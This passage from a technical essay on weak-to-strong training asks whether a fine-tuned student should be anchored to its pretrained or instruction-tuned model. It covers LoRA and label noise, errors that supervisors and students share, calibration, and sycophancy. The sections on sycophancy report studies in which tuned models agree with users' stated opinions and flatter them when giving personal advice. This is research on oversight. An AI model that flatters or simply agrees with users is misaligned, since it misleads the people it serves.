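Burns and colleagues compared linear probes on a frozen model with full fine-tuning, training both on true labels. On a subset of their language tasks, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. The probes used only the model's final activations, so probes on a different layer might have been more accurate.

Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before training the probe on true labels raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, closing 6 points of the 10-point gap. Freezing the activations would have prevented this improvement. The probe was noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers, so the model's activations distinguished right from wrong better than its answers did.

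Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels first and then using a probe-based method to find the correct answers. But their 78% accuracy came from a probe trained on true labels, and a probe trained on the same weak labels might bring the errors back.

Low rank can also keep a model from learning correct lessons. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available model Llama-2-7B on programming questions and answers, then tested it on 164 programming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved after four passes through the data, or eight for full fine-tuning.

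| Rank | Trainable numbers per 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | Share of the matrix | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 131,072 | 0.8% | 35.8 |
| 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% | 41.7 |
| 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% | 49.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% | 49.7 |

Full fine-tuning made changes with a rank 10 to 100 times higher than typical LoRA settings allow. In mathematics, though, LoRA at rank 64 nearly matched full fine-tuning, solving 62.4% of test problems compared with 64.2%. The researchers suggest this is because mathematics problems in English are closer to the pretraining data than code is. Training data close to what the model already knows therefore seems to need a smaller update, as supporters of anchoring would hope. But popular misconceptions are also close to the pretraining data, so a small update may be enough to teach them too.

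### Probes and adapters trained on weak labels

In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues found no improvement over full fine-tuning from LP-FT, or from LoRA at any rank they tested. LP-FT may not have helped because they initialized the output layer of their language students with the weights the base model used to predict "0" and "1" instead of random ones, which probably left less damage for LP-FT to prevent. They describe all these experiments as preliminary and say that better tuning might change the results.

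Stronger weight decay and dropout did not help significantly either. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, not towards its pretrained value. It also does very little in a short run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps shrink the parameters by about 0.1%. Dropout switches off random units during training to keep the model from relying too heavily on any one of them. Neither method refers to the base model, so their failure is weak evidence about anchors that do. Weight decay on LoRA's matrices does pull the student towards the base model, because the student returns to it as A and B shrink to zero.

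EleutherAI tested tighter limits by training two kinds of probe on weak labels, using activations from the middle of Llama 3 8B. One was a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which answered each question by averaging the weak labels of the 50 training examples with the most similar activations. Averaging works well against random errors. If all 50 examples have the same true answer and each label independently has a 30% chance of being wrong, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. But if the supervisor got all 50 wrong for the same reason, the probe repeats the mistake.

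The researchers used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to remove the 10% of the training data where the probes disagreed most with the weak labels, and to relabel the data for a new student. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes sometimes did better on individual datasets. Averaging over more than 50 neighbours, which favours whatever is most prominent in the activations, lowered accuracy on most datasets.

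EleutherAI's ordinary student was a rank-8 LoRA model, so the results are evidence against limiting the update more tightly than rank 8. They do not show whether LoRA copies fewer errors than full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues' probes followed broadly the same trends as their fully fine-tuned students but were less accurate.

### Random errors and the limits of a low rank

The best evidence that LoRA resists wrong labels concerns random errors. In *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, Steele (2026) starts by counting parameters. A rank-r update to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) independent parameters, slightly fewer than the entries in its factors A and B, because different pairs can have the same product. If there are more training examples than independent parameters, no update of that rank can fit every possible set of labels.

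For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, the threshold is 65,472 examples. Many weak-to-strong experiments use fewer, including the 50,000 chess puzzles in the original study, and LoRA usually adapts many matrices at once. Below the threshold, the theorem does not guarantee that there are any errors the adapter cannot fit. Steele also cautions that the threshold is only a rough guide for classification, where the student must choose the right class but need not match an exact number.

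Steele trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic, with some of the training labels randomly changed. Even after 50 epochs, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the wrong labels. Adapters of rank 32 and 64 came close to fitting all the training labels, even when 40% of them were wrong. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It reports that the gradients spread over more directions while a network memorizes corrupted labels, then contract to fewer once it has fitted them.

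With 30% of the labels wrong, the best rank was about 8. Steele's theory gives the expected error, up to constants, as

r^(−2α) + (1 + η) r d / n,

where n is the number of examples, η is the share of wrong labels and α describes how quickly extra rank stops helping. The first term falls as the rank rises, because the student can learn more of the task. The second rises, because the student also fits more noise. The best rank is proportional to

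[ n / (d(1 + η)) ]^(1/(2α + 1)).

If α is 1, increasing the share of wrong labels from 0 to 40% lowers the best rank by only about 11%. If this is right, a developer who suspects many labels are wrong has little reason to choose a much lower rank.

Steele also uses rank to find wrong labels. The method trains one adapter of rank 4 and another of rank 16, then flags examples that the larger adapter fits much better. With 30% of the news labels wrong, it found 91% of the wrong ones, and 91% of the examples it flagged were wrong. But its classification accuracy was 91.5%, about the same as with ordinary training. It would also miss a simple systematic error, because both adapters would fit it equally well.

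Steele does not compare LoRA directly with full fine-tuning. The paper cites Biderman and colleagues for the observation that LoRA is more robust to wrong labels, but their experiments measure learning and forgetting, not robustness to wrong labels. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) describes more relevant work by Kim and colleagues, who found that the limited capacity of small adapters makes them more robust to wrong labels but also makes it harder for them to learn from correct ones.

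### Simple errors that a linear probe can copy

A linear probe is about as limited as a student can be, but it can still copy its supervisor's systematic errors. In the probe experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor used only some of the student's features, and the student barely improved on its supervisor unless the errors were random.

After training on 13,000 labels with systematic errors, the student agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned many of the errors. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to limited data and a light penalty on the probe's weights.

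The researchers also combined systematic and random errors by taking labels from a supervisor that used 300 activations and changing some of those labels at random. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the random changes. The student had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Limiting the update therefore helps most against errors that take many separate adjustments to copy. It does little to stop the model from learning a rule such as "accept familiar warnings" if the model already represents familiarity. A tighter limit may even make the model more likely to learn such a rule when the correct answer depends on a more complicated combination of features.

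The student's representation also affects which errors it can learn. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses linear models in which some features indicate an example's group instead of the correct answer. One part of the student's expected error grows with the number of these group features it learns from its teacher. A student whose representation overlaps little with the teacher's may therefore avoid errors that a low-rank limit would not prevent.

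### Low rank and forgetting

LoRA's reputation for staying close to the base model comes mainly from measurements of forgetting. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting by testing fine-tuned models on common-sense and science questions unrelated to the new training. After fine-tuning on programming questions, the average score was 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA also preserved more of these abilities than weight decay or dropout did. After fine-tuning on mathematics, however, rank-256 LoRA caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning, with an average score of 56.7% compared with 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

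Part of this advantage could come from LoRA learning less. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared models that fitted the new task equally well and found that LoRA still forgot less. But with large learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, because a low-rank update can still be large.

A developer can limit the size of the update as well as its rank. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still caused a substantial loss of earlier abilities. Adding a penalty on the update, weighted toward changes more likely to damage those abilities, reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. Increasing the overall penalty reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned the new task less well or more slowly.

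None of these measurements shows whether the student copied its supervisor's errors on the task it was trained for. A student could keep all its general knowledge and still repeat every mistake its supervisor makes about health warnings.

### When a penalty on size corrects the supervisor

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out exactly when limiting the student's weights can correct its teacher in a simplified setting. Both models predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. The teacher trains on noisy true answers and the student on the teacher's answers to new inputs. Each minimizes

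average squared error + λ × (sum of its squared weights),

a method called ridge regression. The penalty λ can differ between the two models.

If the student has unlimited data, its weights are simply the teacher's divided by 1 + λ. Suppose there are 500 inputs and the teacher trains on 2,000 examples with a noise variance of 1 and no penalty. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the teacher's expected squared error is about 0.33. A student with a λ of 1/3 multiplies all the teacher's weights by 0.75. This loses some of the signal but removes more of the noise, so the student's error is

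0.25² × 1 + 0.75² × 0.33 ≈ 0.25.

The student outperforms the teacher because the teacher overfitted its training data. The teacher could have avoided this with its own penalty. The best penalty is the noise variance times the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, which is 0.25 here and would have given an error of about 0.24.

Moniri and Hassani prove that a student cannot outperform a teacher whose penalty is at or above the best value. The teacher's weights are already small enough, and the student's penalty can only shrink them further. If the teacher's penalty is too low, a student with more examples than input features can outperform the teacher with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer examples than input features needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no value works.

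Dividing every weight by the same positive number would do little to correct a misconception. When a yes-or-no answer depends only on whether the weighted sum is positive, this changes the student's confidence but none of its answers.

A student can do better if its penalty is lower in a direction it learned in pretraining. In a second version of the model, pretraining has given the student a direction whose alignment with the correct one is ζ, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The difference between the student's error and the teacher's becomes

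Δ − ζ² Δ_Γ,

where Δ is the difference under an ordinary penalty and Δ_Γ is never negative. Halving the alignment therefore cuts the benefit to a quarter. With a high enough ζ, the student can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. In simulations against such a teacher, students with a poorly aligned direction never did better, while students with a well-aligned one did so for some values of λ.

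A misleading direction does no harm in this model, because when ζ is 0 the result is the same as with an ordinary penalty. But the teacher's errors come from random noise and are unrelated to what the student learned in pretraining. If the teacher and student had learned the same misconception from similar text, the error could lie in the direction the student's penalty restrains least.

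## Whether the supervisor and the pretrained model make the same mistakes

A weak label can correct the pretrained prior only on questions where the supervisor is right and the prior is wrong. The number of such questions depends on how accurate the two are and how often both are wrong on the same question.

### Why overlap matters as much as accuracy

On a task with two possible answers, the prior might be right 80% of the time and the labels 75%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. They therefore agree on 65% of questions, and they are right on 60/65, or 92%, of those. The table shows what happens if they are wrong together more or less often while their accuracies stay the same.

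| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | Prior right when they disagree | Accuracy with a perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 5% (independent) | 65% | 92% | 57% | 95% |
| 15% | 85% | 82% | 67% | 85% |
| 20% | 95% | 79% | 100% | 80% |

Where the supervisor and the pretrained model agree, the labels and the anchor favour the same answer, so no penalty weight can correct a mistake they share. The weight matters only where they disagree. If their errors are independent, a developer who always knew which one to trust could raise accuracy from the pretrained model's 80% to 95%. If both are wrong on 15% of questions, that developer could reach only 85%. In the last row, the supervisor is wrong wherever the pretrained model is, so the labels cannot correct any of the pretrained model's mistakes.

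Overlapping errors also change how much weight a label should get. Suppose the supervisor and the pretrained model are both wrong on the same 15% of questions, but a developer applies Bayes' rule as if their errors were independent. The developer will be 92% sure of shared answers that are right only 82% of the time. When the two disagree, the developer will give the label a 43% chance of being right, although the true figure is 33%.

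This arithmetic treats each question separately. A student could correct a shared mistake by generalizing from other questions, but the evidence below suggests this is rare.

### A measure of similarity that allows for accuracy

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of two-answer questions even if their errors are independent. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

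k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. The expected agreement is the agreement that independent errors would produce, a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. In the example above it is 0.65, so k is 0 when the errors are independent and (0.85 − 0.65)/0.35, or about 0.57, when the models are wrong together on 15% of questions.

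Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extend this measure in two ways. On multiple-choice questions, they count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They also use the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers. Observed agreement becomes the average over questions of

Σ p₁(o) p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options o, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models give to each option. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives two options 0.49 and 0.51 and the other gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their top answers differ, but the new measure puts their agreement at about 0.50.

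The researchers call the result chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It corrects for accuracy using the average probability each model gives to the correct option, so a developer needs the correct answers to calculate it.

### Similarity and the gain from weak labels

Goel and colleagues used this measure to study weak-to-strong training. They paired each of four supervisors (roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of the language datasets from the original study. They used low-rank adaptation and the auxiliary confidence loss, so every student already had some anchor.

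Before training each student on weak labels, they measured how similar its answers were to its supervisor's. The student at this stage was the base model with a trained classifier head, so its answers were not zero-shot predictions. They defined the gain as the student's accuracy after weak-to-strong training minus its accuracy before. Unlike the performance gap recovered (PGR), the gain shows whether the weak labels improved on what the student could already do.

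The gain was larger on tasks where the student and supervisor differed more, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But a student that knows little about a task also differs from its supervisor, and it has more room to improve. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35. Similarity then accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation, so most of the original relationship came from differences in accuracy.

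Similarity also varied across tasks but hardly at all between model pairs on the same task. The 180 training runs are therefore weaker evidence about similarity than 180 independent comparisons would be, and some other property of the 15 tasks could explain part of the result. Goel and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that similarity causes smaller gains.

The table gives average accuracies. The gaps are from the paper, and the accuracies in the middle column follow from them.

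| Model | Accuracy (%) | Gap to the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1 | – |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2 | +4.1 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5 | +7.4 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 | +11.2 |
| Perfect choice between supervisor and true-label student | 89.2 | +14.1 |

The last row counts a question as solved if either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels gets it right. Goel and colleagues present this as a higher ceiling than the usual one because it includes knowledge that only the supervisor has. To reach it, a developer would have to know which model to believe on every question.

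These averages also indicate how much the two models' errors overlap. The student trained on true labels got 13.7% of questions wrong, and the supervisor got about 21% of those right (2.9% of all questions). If their errors had been independent, the supervisor would have got about 79% of them right. Some of the overlap probably comes from questions that are hard for any model or have a wrong answer in the dataset. Averaging over easy and hard datasets also exaggerates the overlap. Even so, the supervisor could have corrected few of the mistakes that the student still made after training on true labels.

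Goel and colleagues then divided the questions by whether the supervisor and the true-label student were right. The next table shows how often the student trained on weak labels was right in each group.

| Supervisor | True-label student | New questions (%) | Training questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | about 97 | about 98 |
| Wrong | Right | 71.9 | about 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2 | about 59 |
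| Wrong | Wrong | about 12 | about 9 |

When the supervisor and the pretrained model were both wrong, training on weak labels produced the right answer only 12% of the time. Even that may be due to chance, because about 10% of a model's answers changed when the researchers trained it on a different random half of the data.

When only the supervisor was wrong, the student repeated the supervisor's error on about 44% of the training questions but only 28% of new ones. The student therefore relied more on its own knowledge when it had not seen a label for the question. When only the supervisor was right, the student answered 59% of the training questions correctly but only 42% of new ones. A tighter anchor would probably make the student repeat fewer of the supervisor's errors, but also keep less of what only the supervisor knew.

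On the test questions, the supervisor was wrong and the true-label student right about three times as often as the reverse. An anchor with the true-label student's knowledge would therefore have helped much more often than it hurt. But the initial student was less accurate than the supervisor, so the same comparison using its answers would favour the supervisor's labels.

The results also leave out the cases where an anchor would be most useful. Goel and colleagues tested three weaker supervisors but dropped them because, on some tasks, these supervisors were less accurate than the initial student and made the student worse.

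### More capable models share more errors

Errors seem to become more alike as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared them on two sets of difficult questions. Within each group, they measured how similar each model was to models from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, and the rise was steeper for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

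Kim, Garg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
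| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others, but so did accurate models from different companies. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Labels from several companies' models may therefore be less independent than they seem.

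Random choice is a low baseline for how often two wrong models agree, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one. Their measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which is what matters for weak labels. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models always give the same answer.

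In another test, one model graded others using its own answers. It overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The EM posterior can overstate a supervisor's accuracy in the same way.

Neither study shows that a strong student shares more errors with a weak supervisor as the student improves. Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability, but a weak supervisor makes many mistakes that a stronger model does not. The trend is more relevant to a developer who replaces a weak supervisor with a better one, because the more accurate supervisor may also share more mistakes with the student.

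### Planted errors with the same error rate

Experimenters can control where label errors fall, which they cannot easily do with real supervisors. Burns and colleagues planted errors at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on questions where the ceiling model was least confident, and on questions where it was most confidently correct. In each version, they reversed enough true labels to match a weak model's error rate, yet the PGR varied widely.

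Both how easily the student can learn the supervisor's errors and how much those errors overlap with the student's own mistakes could matter here. An error can be easy to learn even if the student would never have made it on its own, in which case anchoring the student to its original answer could prevent the error.

If the labels are wrong only where the ceiling model is confidently right, their errors don't overlap with that model's mistakes, and a prior as good as the ceiling model could correct every wrong label. If the labels are wrong where the ceiling model is least confident, the overlap is probably high, since an unsure model is often wrong. The prior is also likely to be near 0.5 on such questions, so an anchor would do little to counteract a wrong label. The experiment did not include an anchor to the pretrained prior, so these predictions are untested.

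Planting errors in the labels could also test whether overlap itself reduces the gain from weak labels. Goel and colleagues say that establishing this would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which they call an open problem. An experiment on labels alone avoids that problem, because a researcher could keep the labels 75% accurate and vary the share of their errors that fall where the base model is already wrong.

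### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

A developer without true answers can measure how often the student and supervisor agree, but not how often they are wrong together. On a two-answer task, 85% agreement fits the example with 15% shared errors. It also fits two sources that are each right about 92% of the time and make independent mistakes.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* proves a related limit for students that learn a linear function of the labels. A simplified version of its example uses three independent inputs, u, z and v, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent only u and z, so with unlimited data it learns 2u + z. The true answer is either u/2 + v or its negative.

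| True answer | Supervisor's mean squared error | Student's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

In both cases the student drops v from the supervisor's label. This makes the student worse if v was the correct part of the label and better if v was an error. The inputs, the labels and the student's predictions are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show whether training on the labels helped.

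Some theories estimate the student's gain from its misfit, which is how far its predictions remain from the weak labels after training. Xu and colleagues give the general form of these results as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε).

In the example, the misfit is the average of v², which is 1 in both cases. When the student gets worse, the bound holds only if the correction term ε is at least 2. Xu and colleagues show that ε vanishes in the ideal case where the student's predictions match the average of the supervisors that could have produced it. A large misfit is therefore encouraging only if there is reason to think ε is small.

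A few true labels can help choose between supervisors when unlabelled data are not enough. *Accuracy Is Not Value* finds that the number of labels needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. There is at most one fewer unresolved difference than there are supervisors. These results assume squared error and a linear student, so they do not give the number of labels needed for a fine-tuned language model.

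To detect shared errors, the developer has to spend some scarce expert time on questions where the student and supervisor agree, because checking their disagreements reveals none of these errors. In the opening example, a random sample of 100 agreed answers would contain about 8 wrong answers if the two erred independently and about 18 if they were wrong together on 15% of questions.

### People and small models as supervisors

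Results from small-model supervisors may be misleading about human supervisors if people share more of the pretrained model's mistakes than small models do. That seems likely for popular misconceptions, which people may believe and the student's training text may repeat. Small models also make some mistakes because they lack capacity, and a larger model can often avoid those.

But human supervisors might share fewer mistakes with the pretrained model than the supervisors in the original study did. Those supervisors and their students had the same pretraining data, so they could have absorbed the same false claims. People also misread questions, get tired and click the wrong button, and there is no obvious reason for a language model to make those mistakes on the same questions. They also learn things from work and daily life that few people write down, so the model may not have learned them.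 The overlap may therefore depend on the subject, and be greater for health myths than for careless arithmetic errors.

Some evidence comes from *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), which compared language models' wrong answers with students' wrong answers to the same multiple-choice questions. When the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answered incorrectly, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time. The largest, with 72 billion, did so 59.3% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong answers would give 33%.

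Large and small models thus both make recognizably human mistakes. The popular answers may just be the most plausible ones, though, and the figures do not measure how often people and models get the same questions wrong. No one seems to have directly compared people and small models of equal accuracy as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having children of about eight or nine supervise a strong model, which would test human errors without needing questions that no adult can answer.

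Measuring the overlap would take less work than training new students. A researcher could choose 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers rest on experiments, records or proofs instead of common opinion. Human supervisors, a small fine-tuned model and the large base model would each answer all of them. Suppose the base model is wrong on 200 questions, and the people and the small model are each wrong on 250. Independent errors would put both the base model and a given supervisor in the wrong on about 50 questions. If the small model shares 90 of the base model's mistakes and the people share 140, the small model's labels could correct 110 of them and the people's labels only 60. (These numbers are invented.)

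A difference that large would be clear with 1,000 questions but could easily be due to chance with 100. The researcher should compare questions of similar difficulty, because hard questions produce shared errors even between sources that have nothing else in common. Mistakes in the answer key would also look like shared errors, because two sources that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. The base model's answers depend on its prompt, so the measurement should use the same prompt as the anchor.

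## Whether to anchor to a base model or an instruction-tuned one

Developers usually turn a base model into a chat model with two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. In preference training, it learns to write replies that people prefer, or that a reward model trained on people's ratings scores highly. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers a plain question without a carefully built prompt. The training also shifts the model's answers towards what raters approve of and changes the probabilities it assigns to them.

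With a KL penalty or a mixed target, the student and the anchor can be different models. A developer could fine-tune a base model while holding it close to the predictions of its instruction-tuned version. Weight interpolation and limited updates do not allow this, because they keep the student close to the model it started from.

### Why an anchor needs calibrated probabilities

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), we group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers a probability of 0.7 and gets 42 of them right, and gives another 40 a probability of 0.9 and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0 and 0.15, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06.

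Every anchor that acts on answers uses these probabilities as weights. Suppose a base model and its tuned version are both right on 70% of a set of questions, but the base model assigns its answers a probability of 0.7 and the tuned model assigns them 0.95. A supervisor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, disagrees with one of these answers. Bayes' rule then gives the base model's answer a probability of 0.37, so the supervisor's label replaces it, as it should. The tuned model's answer gets 0.83, so it is kept even though the supervisor is more reliable.

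Overconfidence also makes the weight of a KL penalty, λ, less useful. If the penalty has the prior as its first argument, it preserves an answer of probability c when a hard yes-or-no label contradicts it only if λ exceeds 1/(2c − 1). For answers between 0.6 and 0.95, the threshold falls from 5 to 1.11, so a developer can choose a λ that protects the confident answers and lets labels correct the doubtful ones. If nearly all the answers have probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99, their thresholds lie between 1.02 and 1.11, so the penalty protects either almost every answer or almost none.

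### What tuning does to confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a loss of calibration. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the finding, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but instruction and preference training hurt their calibration even when accuracy improves.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six openly available base models and their tuned versions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The tuned models first received the same plain prompt as the base models. The test was then repeated with the chat template, the formatting that divides a conversation into turns.

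| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Tuned accuracy, chat template (%) | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, plain prompt | Tuned ECE, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
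| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the damage came from the training, and the chat template added a little. The tuned model had a worse Brier score in all six pairs. This score is the mean squared error of the probabilities, and it penalizes both wrong answers and misplaced confidence. The tuned models chose the right option more often, but the base models gave better probabilities, and an anchor uses the probabilities.

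Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than in the user's message, giving "true" a probability about 16 percentage points higher on average when asked whether the answer was true. A developer who builds an anchor by asking a tuned model to check candidate answers should therefore put those answers in the user's message.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) tested seven base models and their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. The base models had ECEs of 0.02 to 0.07, and the tuned versions had ECEs of 0.33 to 0.66. Tuning raised accuracy in three of the seven and lowered it in four. Averaging the base and tuned weights recovered much of the calibration. On a set of difficult science questions, a mixture with 70% of the weight on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 33.0%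 and an ECE of 0.065, compared with 29.1% and 0.320 for the tuned model alone. The researchers chose that mixture by its test results, but they report that an equal mix works well as a default. Such a mixture might make a good anchor, though nobody seems to have tried it with weak labels.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why pretraining produces calibration. Suppose a model gives its yes-or-no answers a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce its average cross-entropy loss from about 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict which answer it is about to give. SFT uses the same loss, but preference training does not. In one family of Mistral models, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than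 the version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

If this explanation is right, a base model's probabilities will match the answers in text like its training data. On exam questions, those answers are mostly correct. But a model that gives the knuckle-cracking myth as much weight as its training text does will be wrong about joints, even though it is perfectly calibrated to that text. Good calibration on MMLU is therefore little evidence that a base model is a good anchor on popular misconceptions.

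### Truthfulness and flattery in the same model

Tuning can change a model's accuracy on misconceptions more than its general knowledge. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from base models to final releases. After tuning, accuracy changed by only a few points on three multiple-choice datasets but by up to 17 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The benchmark's creators had already found base models substantially less accurate than chat models of similar ability. This favours a tuned anchor for questions about misconceptions, although the tuned models may also have been better at using the style of the answers to pick the right one.

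Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, could be a reason not to anchor to the tuned model. Yao and colleagues put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before a question, where B was wrong, and measured how much it reduced the correct answer's lead over B in log-odds. The answer changes only if this reduction is larger than the original lead. In an invented example, the user's opinion reduces a base model's lead from 1 to -0.5 and a tuned model's lead from 6 to 3. Only the base model changes its answer, even though the opinion shifts the tuned model's log-odds twice as much.

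In the measurements, instruction tuning increased a model's typical lead for its top answer over the runner-up by a factor of 2 to 20. Every base model already gave the user's opinion about one unit of log-odds more weight than a sentence that merely mentioned the option. Tuning raised this difference to between two and four units in three of the model families. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found a similar increase inside Llama 3.1 8B, where ten of the components behind agreement with the user had more than twice the effect after tuning.

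*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three open models through each stage of training. The table gives the range of sycophancy scores across the three models, in per cent.

| Test | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after rebuttals | 59–78 | 51–61 | 43–68 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71–72 | 80–92 | 92–94 |
| Flatters the user when giving personal advice | 41–53 | 75–84 | 74–87 |

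Stopping after SFT would therefore give an anchor that keeps more of the base model's calibration but has most of the final model's sycophancy.

The result for rebuttals seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, whose base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected, while the tuned ones often dropped theirs. But the user in Yao and colleagues' test said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, which may move a base model more because its answers have smaller leads over the alternatives. Some of the base models' steadiness may also be repetition. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that base models held their position better than tuned ones after one disagreement but tended to produce the same output turn after turn. It found no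 clear difference between them on questions with a false presupposition, which are the closest to popular misconceptions.

The developer can keep much of this sycophancy from reaching the student during training by computing the anchor from a question that contains nobody's opinion, so that there is no user to agree with. The problem is harder to avoid when the task is to judge replies to real users, because those users often state their beliefs in their messages.

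### Counting the same opinions twice

A tuned anchor can also reflect the opinions of the people who rated its replies. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes training on such ratings as conditioning a pretrained prior on evidence about human preferences. If a weak supervisor resembles those raters, training on the supervisor's labels adds much the same evidence again.

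The solution for reward training with a KL penalty shows how this works. Let b(y) be the base model's probability for answer y, r₁ the reward from the original raters and λ₁ the penalty weight in their training. The tuned model's probability is then proportional to b(y) exp(r₁(y)/λ₁). If a developer uses this model as the anchor for a second round, with reward r₂ from the weak supervisor and penalty weight λ₂, the student ends at

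s(y) ∝ b(y) exp( r₁(y)/λ₁ + r₂(y)/λ₂ ).

If the two rewards are equal and the two penalty weights are equal, the exponent is 2r(y)/λ. The developer would get the same student by anchoring to the base model with half the penalty weight, so the anchor has doubled the supervisor's influence, which it was supposed to restrain.

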